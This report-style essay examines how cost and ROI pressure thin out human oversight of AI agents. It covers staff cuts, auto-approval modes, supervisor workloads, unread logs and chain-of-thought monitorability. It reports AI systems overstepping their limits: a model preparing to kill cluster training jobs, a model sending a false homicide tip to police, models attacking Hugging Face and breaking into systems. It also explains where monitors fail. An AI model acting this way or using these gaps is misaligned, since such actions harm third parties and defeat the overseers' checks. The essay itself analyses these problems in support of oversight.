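Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025 at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue that were piloting or using AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technology. About 80% reported workforce reductions. Companies with higher returns from the technology reported cuts at nearly the same rate as those with modest or negative results. Gartner analyst Helen Poitevin concluded that cuts may free up money in the budget but do not produce returns.

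The survey doesn't establish how cutting staff affects what companies get out of AI, because companies that cut may differ in other ways from those that don't. For example, financially struggling companies might cut staff more often and also get less out of AI whether or not they cut. Companies that cut would then get less out of AI on average, even if the cuts themselves had no effect.

| | Healthy companies | Struggling companies |
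|---|---|---|
| Cut staff | 70 | 90 |
| High returns among those that cut | 42 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Did not cut staff | 30 | 10 |
| High returns among those that did not cut | 15 (50%) | 3 (30%) |

In both groups, cutting staff raises the chance of high returns by ten percentage points. But 81% of the 96 companies with high returns cut staff, as did 79% of the other 104. A survey comparing these nearly equal rates would not reveal the benefit. With different figures, the same comparison could hide harm from staff cuts.

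Poitevin told Fortune that the cuts at many companies seemed to be small and one-time. A company that removes 1% of its staff counts as one of the 80%, but it would hardly expect its returns to change much. Severance costs also come before the savings, so a company that had just made cuts might report poor returns in 2025 and better ones a year later.

Job cuts could weaken oversight even if they don't raise returns, because executives may make them when they expect higher returns or want to show that AI is working. Poitevin believes many CEOs turn to layoffs to demonstrate quick returns. If so, some companies may be losing people who could check their AI systems and gaining little. Companies that notice this have a financial reason to stop cutting jobs.

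Gartner's 80% rate of workforce reductions is compatible with the near-zero effect that Baslandze and colleagues found. Gartner surveyed only large companies that use or test autonomous technology, and it counted how many had made reductions, not how large the reductions were. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed companies of all sizes, with a median of 118 employees, and asked for the change due to AI. The 0.8% cut that large companies expected would remove only 80 jobs from a workforce of 10,000, but the company would still count as having reduced its workforce.

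Other countries show a similar pattern. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their company over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. According to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, they responded between November 2025 and January 2026, and about one in twenty companies expected a cut of more than 5%.

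A few companies have gone much further. In February 2026 the payments company Block laid off 40% of its staff as it used more AI to automate its work. *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, expects AI agents to appear on organization charts, with employees responsible for training and deploying them. It also quotes an Amazon vice president who considers revenue growth the ultimate measure of AI's usefulness, so even technology companies don't agree on what AI should deliver.

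Layoff announcements suggest that AI-related cuts are increasing. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) counts 54,836 US job cuts announced in 2025 that employers attributed to AI. Angelo reports another 49,135 in the first four months of 2026. These figures include jobs that no AI system has taken over. Some technology companies cut staff to free up money for data centers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that some employers blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

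The effect on oversight depends partly on whose jobs disappear. The finance executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected routine clerical workers' share of employment to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028. They most often expected AI to replace administrative work, data entry and customer service, and to enhance accounting, finance and management. If they are right, most of the people who leave won't have been formally responsible for checking AI. Some will have caught errors anyway, like a clerk who types in an invoice and notices that the amount looks wrong. The surveys of job losses don't measure how many of the lost posts involved formal or informal checking.

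Most companies have avoided layoffs even in customer service, one of the areas where they can replace people most easily. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer-service leaders worldwide in September and October 2025 and found that 31% had made AI-driven layoffs or planned to by early 2027. Far more were giving their human agents new tasks (85%) or moving them into new roles (75%). But 63% were shrinking their frontline staff by not replacing everyone who left, and 80% felt pressure to change their workforce.

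Gartner describes the new tasks as higher-value work that supports growth and loyalty, which sounds more like sales calls than checking AI's answers. If the tasks do include checking, oversight would increase even as total staff fell, but Gartner doesn't report how much time people spend reviewing AI.

### Klarna's return to human agents

In February 2024, Klarna introduced a customer-service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. According to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*, the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, and Klarna said the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also stopped hiring and let its headcount fall from about 5,527 in 2022 to about 2,907 in 2025. According to The Information, Klarna reported in its stock-market listing filing that the chatbot saved $39 million in 2024.

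In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always talk to a human. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. His statement is unusually direct support for the idea that companies overvalue the savings they can measure, because he had promoted the strategy himself.

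The reversal was much smaller than it looked in the headlines. Klarna had two new freelance agents at the time, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company still wasn't replacing employees who left. Klarna had also never stopped using people for customer service. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the company was already using a few thousand human agents through outside contractors, and Siemiatkowski hoped the new freelancers would eventually replace them.

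Klarna also kept expanding its use of AI. By November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Customer Experience Dive notes that Klarna's third-quarter spending on customer service and operations still rose to $50 million, from $42 million a year earlier. That increase is consistent with real savings, because the number of active users grew by 32%, to 114 million, and spending per user fell by about 10%, from roughly 49 cents to 44 cents. The assistant may have contributed to that fall, though costs per user often fall as a company grows.

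It's less clear how much quality suffered. Klarna reported no drop in customer satisfaction after it introduced the assistant, and later said satisfaction was on par with human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained about generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle more complicated questions. Both accounts could be true if most questions were simple, because a high average score can hide poor service in a few difficult cases. Leggett also suspected that Klarna had emphasized savings to look good before its stock-market listing, in which case investor pressure contributed along with Klarna's own ROI calculations.

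Siemiatkowski said the change was about service quality and Klarna's brand. The new human agents were hired to talk to customers, not to check the chatbot's answers. They provide some oversight, because a customer who suspects a mistake can ask a person to correct it, but they are unlikely to hear about wrong answers that customers believe.

### Commonwealth Bank's withdrawn job cuts

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that 45 of them were in customer service, where a new AI voice bot was to take over work on incoming calls. The bank said the bot had already reduced the calls staff had to handle, by 2,000 a week according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

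Even if this was true, it's hard to see how it justified cutting 45 posts. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, which is a week's work for about nine people. Breaks and paperwork would raise that number, but probably not to 45. The bank may have expected the bot to take over more calls later.

Staff said calls were increasing. The bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts, apologized and let the affected employees choose to stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment.

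The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant after all. The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for several months. This was an ordinary mistake in forecasting workload, and no party said the voice bot had given customers wrong information. The withdrawn cuts covered about 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-center staff.

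The bank's employees could see that the forecast was wrong, and they had a union and a tribunal to challenge it through. Many workers elsewhere have neither. American Banker puts union membership at 13.1% of workers in Australia and 9.9% in the United States. A call center's need for more people is also easy to observe from overtime and waiting calls. If the voice bot had given callers confident but wrong answers, it might have shortened the queue at first, and the employees would have had much less evidence to show the tribunal.

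## How cost pressure makes AI systems harder to check

A company that cuts its reviewers can hire them back, but other savings change the AI system, or the staff who understand it, so that the returning reviewers would have less information to work with. The evidence on these savings is uneven. The best of it concerns coding agents, and much of that comes from the companies that sell those agents.

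### Switching off approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Work stops until someone answers the prompt, which can take far longer than the second needed to click. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes. Those users may have been more productive to begin with, but even a much smaller gain would be worth money.

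Many Claude Code users had stopped reading its permission prompts or had turned them off. Users approved 97% of the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permissions altogether. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue.

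People also loosen control as they gain experience. Anthropic studied this in February 2026 using millions of interactions, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Use of automatic approval was about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions and above 40% among those with 750 or more, according to the summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to let the agent carry on and step in when something looks wrong, rather than approving each action first. Growing trust may not explain all of the change. According to the study, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, manual approval was the default, so some people may have taken a while to choose the setting they preferred.

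Without prompts, users no longer see each action before it takes effect, and they can interrupt only if they are watching. But the prompts may have provided little protection. In Anthropic's tests, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It also returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. So it matters a lot whether a company replaces the prompts with another check or skips them.

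Anthropic no longer charges most Claude Code users for the computing that the automated check needs, but employers still pay for the time their employees spend approving actions. This makes human approval look even more expensive by comparison. Having people approve plans might still be worthwhile, because reading one plan takes less time than answering fifty prompts, and people seem to do it more carefully. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions.

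### More agents per supervisor

If a supervisor costs $80,000 a year, supervision costs $80,000 per agent when they watch one agent and $16,000 per agent when they watch five. Most of the possible saving comes from adding these first few agents. Going from ten agents to twenty saves only another $4,000 per agent but halves the attention each one gets.

Suppose each agent asks for help twice an hour and each request takes six minutes. Four agents then fill 48 minutes of every hour, which leaves the supervisor 12 minutes, or three per agent, to check work that no agent has flagged. A fifth agent uses up those 12 minutes. The supervisor still answers every request, so nothing seems wrong, but nobody is looking for mistakes the agents haven't noticed. In practice the time for checking would run out sooner, because requests arrive at irregular times and some take longer than others.

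Stopping an agent also gets harder. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The automated check caught this, but a supervisor busy with another agent might well have missed it.

Surveys of finance departments suggest that many companies expand their use of agents before working out how to manage them. *Agentic AI is spending your clients' money* (Randall, 2026) cites Bain research in which most CFOs were deploying agents faster than they could track the cost. *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 67% of finance teams use AI in accounts payable, but only 39% have built the operating model to run it at scale. These figures don't measure how many agents each person supervises,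 and a company that can't say what its agents cost may not know that number either.

A company can also save money by setting up one agent to do many jobs, instead of a separate agent with its own permissions for each. Finance departments normally separate duties, so that the person who orders goods cannot also release the payment. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, accounting and payments can combine these duties under a single identity. A fraudulent invoice then has to get past only one system, and auditors would find every step in the log under the same name.

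### Longer runs and late discovery

Companies can run AI agents overnight without staffing a night shift. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for research agents that run overnight and return finished code for review by morning.

Such long runs were rare at the start of 2026. In Anthropic's February study, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds, and nearly everything below the 99th percentile had remained fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that people were getting used to giving the agent more freedom. Anthropic has since promoted newer models as suitable for hours of work on large tasks, so these figures probably understate current use.

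The longer an agent runs unchecked, the more often it can repeat a mistake. Suppose a claims agent misreads a policy term at 6 p.m. and starts paying two invalid claims an hour, at $5,000 each. The company loses about $10,000 if someone checks every hour, but $140,000 if nobody checks until 8 a.m. Fourteen 15-minute checks would cost about $165 in wages. If they reliably caught the mistake, they would save money as long as it happened more than about once in 800 nights. Holding the payments until morning would be cheaper still, and customers would hardly notice the delay.

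Short tasks can also go unchecked for a long time. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took more than two months to discover it, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic did so on October 7, 81 days after the model sent the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

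The tip did little damage because the website's records marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. For the same reason, nobody who received it complained, so the mistake could be found only if someone at Anthropic checked what the model had done. There is no sign that Anthropic was trying to save money on checking, but the case shows that a developer with strong reasons to watch its own models can miss an action for months. A company that relies on complaints to find its agent's errors would also miss errors like this one.

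### Thinner records and less readable reasoning

Keeping a record of what an agent did costs very little, but paying people to read it is expensive. If an agent handles 200,000 claims a year and records 20,000 words on each, a year's records take up about 24 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month to store in the cloud. A person would need about 80 minutes to read the record of one claim, and reading them all would take more than 150 full-time employees. Cost pressure therefore gives a company a strong reason to leave the records unread, even though it has little reason to delete them.

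Many AI models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers increasingly use other AI systems to search this text for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI does this wherever customers' copies of its GPT-6 Astra model use tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that OpenAI has said its monitoring system would likely have caught this if it had been running at the time.

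The reasoning also costs money, because vendors bill by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. If the claims agent writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning per claim at $10 per million tokens, the reasoning costs $20,000 a year. Halving the reasoning would save $10,000, an eighth of one reviewer's salary, and an insurer would be unlikely to give up readable reasoning for that. A developer whose models answer a billion such requests would save $50 million at the same price, so the pressure to shorten the reasoning falls mostly on developers.

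Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how shortening a model's reasoning affects its readability. They trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reach correct answers with fewer tokens. Another AI model then gave the reasoning two scores from 0 to 4, one for whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer and one for whether a person could follow it. The researchers combined the scores into one measure of how easy the reasoning is to monitor. They also retrained the model to make its shortened reasoning more informative about its answers, and checked how much of the lost monitorability they could recover while still using fewer tokens.

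| Questions | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Loss recovered by retraining | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| Mixed academic subjects | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| Competition mathematics | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

The losses were modest, and the reasoning remained mostly readable. However, fully explaining a science answer is different from revealing misconduct. *OwlSight* (2026) comes closer to measuring the latter by testing a monitor that looks for problems such as deception. When the researchers removed redundant text from the reasoning and left the answers unchanged, the monitor's average score fell from 69.6 to 65.5. The score multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless ones it clears, so the drop is roughly like going from 83% right on both to 81%. A developer could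 reasonably accept a loss of that size if the savings were large and it spent part of them on more monitoring.

Some newer designs do part of the reasoning without producing any text. In a looped transformer, the model passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, cites research in which such models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, at a time when many businesses were complaining about their AI bills. The savings aren't automatic, because each extra loop in a standard looped transformer adds to the waiting time and the memory needed (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026).

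The Information reported that OpenAI used this technique in part of Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited its use of the design to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of release that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths.

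It's unclear how much of this decline is due to saving money. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed it to the model's greater intelligence rather than its architecture, according to Gizmodo. A more capable model can do more reasoning without writing it out, whatever its design. If Korbak is right, reasoning will get harder to monitor even at companies that spend freely on computing. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind has also found its newest model harder to monitor, though still legible, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

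OpenAI also says that Astra is better behaved than the previous model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. Better behavior would be a good reason to accept some loss of monitorability. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the flags depend partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could come from the monitor having less evidence to work with.

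Competition makes it harder for developers to protect readable reasoning. Davies and Bearman argue that most leading developers seem to value it, but that each may hesitate to protect it without knowing that its rivals will too. They hope that publishing standard measurements would help, although OpenAI published unfavorable results for one of its models, drew a lot of criticism and released the model anyway. Keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance only slightly in some cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that rewarding a small model for keeping its reasoning in one language made it slightly worse at coding and left it about equally good at mathematics.

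A model's internal activity may also reveal what it is doing. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained small models to exploit hints that gave away the answer, then tried to detect when a model had relied on one. A detector that read this activity worked well even if the reasoning never appeared as text. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew in advance which behavior they were looking for, trained the detector on labeled examples of it, and had full access to the models. A company that rents a model over the internet usually sees only the text, so it would depend on the developer to run such a detector.

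### Losing people who can judge the work

Even a complete record is of little use to a reviewer who can't tell a good decision from a bad one. Companies save money by hiring fewer juniors, which may eventually produce a shortage of experts. Young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations has declined in relative terms, and job postings for junior claims adjusters have dropped. Both trends give this theory some early support, but they reflect how many people are starting to learn the work and don't measure whether reviewers of AI systems have become worse at it.

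A company could take years to notice such a loss. Suppose a department has twelve senior reviewers. Two retire every year, and two juniors replace them after five years of training. The department then hires no juniors for three years. It still has twelve seniors for five years after the hiring stops, because the juniors it hired earlier keep finishing their training. Over the next three years, six seniors retire without replacements, leaving six. By the time anyone notices, the manager who saved the junior salaries may have moved on, and anyone who reviewed the AI project has probably already judged it a success.

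The department could hire experienced people from competitors, unless those competitors had made the same cut. It could also speed up training. With simulated cases, a junior might learn in two years what used to take five, and AI tools might be good tutors.

Existing staff can lose skills too. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, and many of those hours probably replace time spent writing code themselves. It is hard to say whether this makes them worse reviewers, because directing an agent and reading its output is also a kind of practice. An insurer could test its own claims handlers fairly cheaply by having them decide thirty old claims a year without AI and tracking their accuracy. It would then know if their skills were declining before it needed them in an emergency.

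### Why agents can be easier to check than people

Human decisions are often poorly documented. A handler who approves a claim may write one line in the file and, a month later, may not remember the reason for the approval. An AI agent can record every document it opened, every rule it applied and every payment it requested. If it misreads a policy term, the company can search its records for every claim that involves the term and correct them. If forty handlers misread the term in different ways, their mistakes would be much harder to find.

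Records also make it possible to investigate incidents afterward. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what happened in the Hugging Face attack. Claude models also broke into several organizations' systems during security tests, in incidents that Fortune (2026) dates back to April. Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, a kind of record that investigators of human misconduct rarely get.

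Some finance chiefs want records of what AI systems do. CFOtech UK's *US CFOs back AI for finance but insist on oversight* (2026) reports that 97% of 100 CFOs surveyed at mid-sized US companies called human oversight critical, and only 14% completely trusted AI to produce accurate accounting data by itself. They wanted systems that do the routine work, document it and pass exceptions to a person with the relevant context. According to the article, assistants improve productivity only a little if accountants must check every transaction. The article also promotes Maximor, a company that sells agents with audit trails, so the survey may be biased toward that conclusion. Companies' demands of vendors are better evidence, and most of the finance leaders in Avalara's survey didn't require logs of an agent's decisions.

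Reviewing only exceptions misses the errors that an agent makes with confidence, so a company would also need to review a random sample of ordinary cases. The quality of the records also matters, because an agent's own account of its reasoning can be wrong or incomplete, whereas a log from the payment system shows where the money went.

Better records can also save money. In the earlier claims department example, the five reviewers broke even at a loss of about $2,860 per error. If better records let them check a claim in a third of the time and catch as many errors, the department would need fewer than two reviewers, and the break-even loss would fall to about $950. Cost pressure can therefore make systems easier to check if the company has to check them anyway, for example because its auditors insist. A company that is free to skip the check saves more by skipping it, so better records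 would not save it money.

### Which choices a company can undo

A company can restore approval prompts, shorten its agents' runs or assign more supervisors within days or weeks. But restoring the prompts may leave some commands unchecked unless the company also deletes users' old permission rules. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules that let commands run without asking, and those rules apply again as soon as a user leaves it. A user who once allowed every Python command would then lose the automated check on those commands and get no prompt in its place.

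A company that starts keeping records late can't recreate the ones it never made. If it kept no logs for a year, nobody can properly investigate that year's decisions, which could matter in a lawsuit.

Usually only the developer can reverse a loss of readable reasoning. Anwar and colleagues, who could retrain the model themselves, recovered roughly a quarter to a half of the loss while keeping most of the savings. A customer can only ask for a different model or switch vendors, which works only while some vendors still offer readable reasoning. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other developers copying its design and taking it further.

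Expertise takes the longest to rebuild, and the other repairs depend on it. Only someone who knows the work can decide well which actions need approval, how often to interrupt a run and what the logs should contain.

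## Whether human checking catches enough errors to earn its cost

Removing reviewers does harm only if they were catching errors. If they caught few, the finance department was right to cut them, even if its business case left out the value of their work. In the claims department example, five reviewers had to catch at least 40% of the agent's serious errors to cover their pay. In experiments, people often catch a smaller share than that, and sometimes they make an AI system's results worse.

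For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which applicants for a software engineering job deserved an interview. Each recruiter judged 44 applications on mathematical ability alone. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone, and others saw recommendations from an AI system that was right about 75% or 85% of the time. Those with AI knew how accurate their system was.

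In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters working alone made the right decision for 72.3% of applicants, compared with about 75% for those with the weaker AI and 74% for those with the stronger AI. Recruiters working alone spent 20 seconds on each application. Those with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds more, while those with the stronger AI spent no extra time. Dell'Acqua concludes that better AI can make people less attentive and their decisions worse, but the evidence for worse decisions is thin. The gap between 75% and 74% could easily be chance, and the weaker AI had a clearer advantage only on a ten-point scale that also took recruiters' confidence into account.

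Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a blunter conclusion from the same figures and would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. The stronger AI would have scored 85% on its own, so the recruiters lowered its accuracy by 11 percentage points. For every 100 applications, they must have overruled at least 11 correct recommendations. A company in that position is paying reviewers who make its decisions less accurate, and an honest estimate of their value would strengthen the case for cutting them.

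### Why people miss errors and overrule good answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People also tend to watch a system less closely once it has worked well for a while. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents make both problems worse, because agents produce more material than anyone can read and tire people with repeated requests for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, their paper, reviews earlier research and does not test agents directly.

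Inattention can also be a reasonable response to a reliable system. If the claims agent makes one serious error in a thousand claims, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. Reading each claim closely takes effort and almost never changes the outcome, so reviewers need some other reason to keep doing it.

But people can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They scored each diagnosis against the combined opinion of five specialists. By that standard, the AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but it didn't make them more accurate on average,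 and it slowed them down by 4%. The clinical history, which the AI system never saw, made them slightly more accurate.

The average combines gains and losses. The predictions helped when the AI system was confident that a patient did not have a condition, and did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. If a suspicious shadow influenced both the radiologist's opinion and the AI's prediction, the radiologist in effect counted it twice.

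Unless training can correct these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues recommend sending most cases either to the AI system alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. A claims department could similarly ask people to decide the agent's uncertain cases without seeing its answers. That would save the cost of reviewing every case, but it wouldn't catch errors the agent makes with confidence.

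Hospital data suggest that people overrule AI less as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They may have become complacent, or they may have learned that the tool was usually right. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but a small increase in wrong diagnoses wouldn't show up in mortality rates.

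### When people improve on AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95% of the arrangements they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. People with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two performed better alone.

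The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. Where people were better, adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. Where the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design for two tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
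|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. As AI improves, more tasks will probably resemble the hotel reviews rather than the birds.

Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, but newer ones have had similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI and extract the results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from the small minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the work, though dividing the work may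 not have caused the improvement.

These averages mostly support the finance department, but most measures of accuracy count all errors equally, even though some cost a company far more than others. A reviewer who wrongly overrules ten $200 payments and stops one fraudulent $50,000 payment makes the agent less accurate but saves the company a lot of money. A company therefore needs to know which errors its reviewers catch, as well as how many.

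### People supervising AI agents

Judging a résumé or an X-ray is also quite different from supervising an agent that takes many steps. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a 2026 paper on developers who use software agents, criticizes most oversight experiments for using artificial tasks. Two experiments from late 2026 come closer to supervising agents, though both are small.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%), even though the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. A company therefore can't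 tell how well its reviewers catch errors by asking how confident they are.

If the five claims reviewers caught 39% of errors, they would prevent 79 a year, worth $394,000, and cost $400,000. The true catch rate could be higher or lower. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. But four of the six tasks contained a defect of some kind, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer who finds less than one serious error a week.

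*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies approval prompts. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

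Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 such requests, half of them unsafe. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 32.5% for people who saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log, and 24% for people who saw the same facts organized around what the action would do. The difference between 32.5% and 24% could be due to chance, but the overall drop from 55% is large. A low catch rate may therefore be due more to how the screen presents a request than to the reviewer.

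Outside the laboratory, many people review AI agents' actions through poor approval prompts, or have no prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 reported problems to the way users reviewed an agent's actions. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompts gave them too little information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that software workers who keep clicking "approve" may be tired or under pressure to deliver, and may not trust the agent at all.

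If that is right, the finance department partly created its own evidence. A company that gives reviewers 2.5 minutes per claim will find that they catch few errors, and may then cut them as a result. Before doing so, it should test how many errors they catch with adequate time and information, and whether catching more errors justifies the extra cost.

### Reviewers as cover for a flawed system

Ineffective human review can do harm beyond the salaries it wastes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people cannot reliably protect the public from a harmful algorithm, so rules that require human oversight provide a false sense of security. Agencies can then adopt algorithms they could not otherwise justify and avoid responsibility for the resulting harm. The blame can easily fall on a reviewer who approved a decision without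 the time or information to question it.

This weakens the worry about ROI pressure. If the claims department would not run its agent without reviewers, but the reviewers catch almost nothing, then keeping them lets everyone avoid asking whether the agent is accurate enough to use. Cutting the reviewers' posts might force managers to consider that question.

However, a company that cuts reviewers to save money may not ask the question either. It could run the same flawed agent with nobody watching, which is no improvement. Green's argument also applies only where oversight fails. With the best screen, Hossain and colleagues' participants refused three-quarters of the unsafe requests, so failure isn't inevitable. Still, the argument rightly puts the burden of proof on companies that rely on reviewers to make an agent safe. They should be able to say how many errors their reviewers catch.

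### Driverless cars and countable outcomes

Replacing people with AI can also make an activity safer. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analyzed more than 270 million miles of driving in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but outside researchers have also found fewer crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile across four markets, although Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin. Both comparisons are with people driving rather than supervising a self-driving car, so they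 strongly support letting the software drive but don't directly measure what an attentive supervisor would add.

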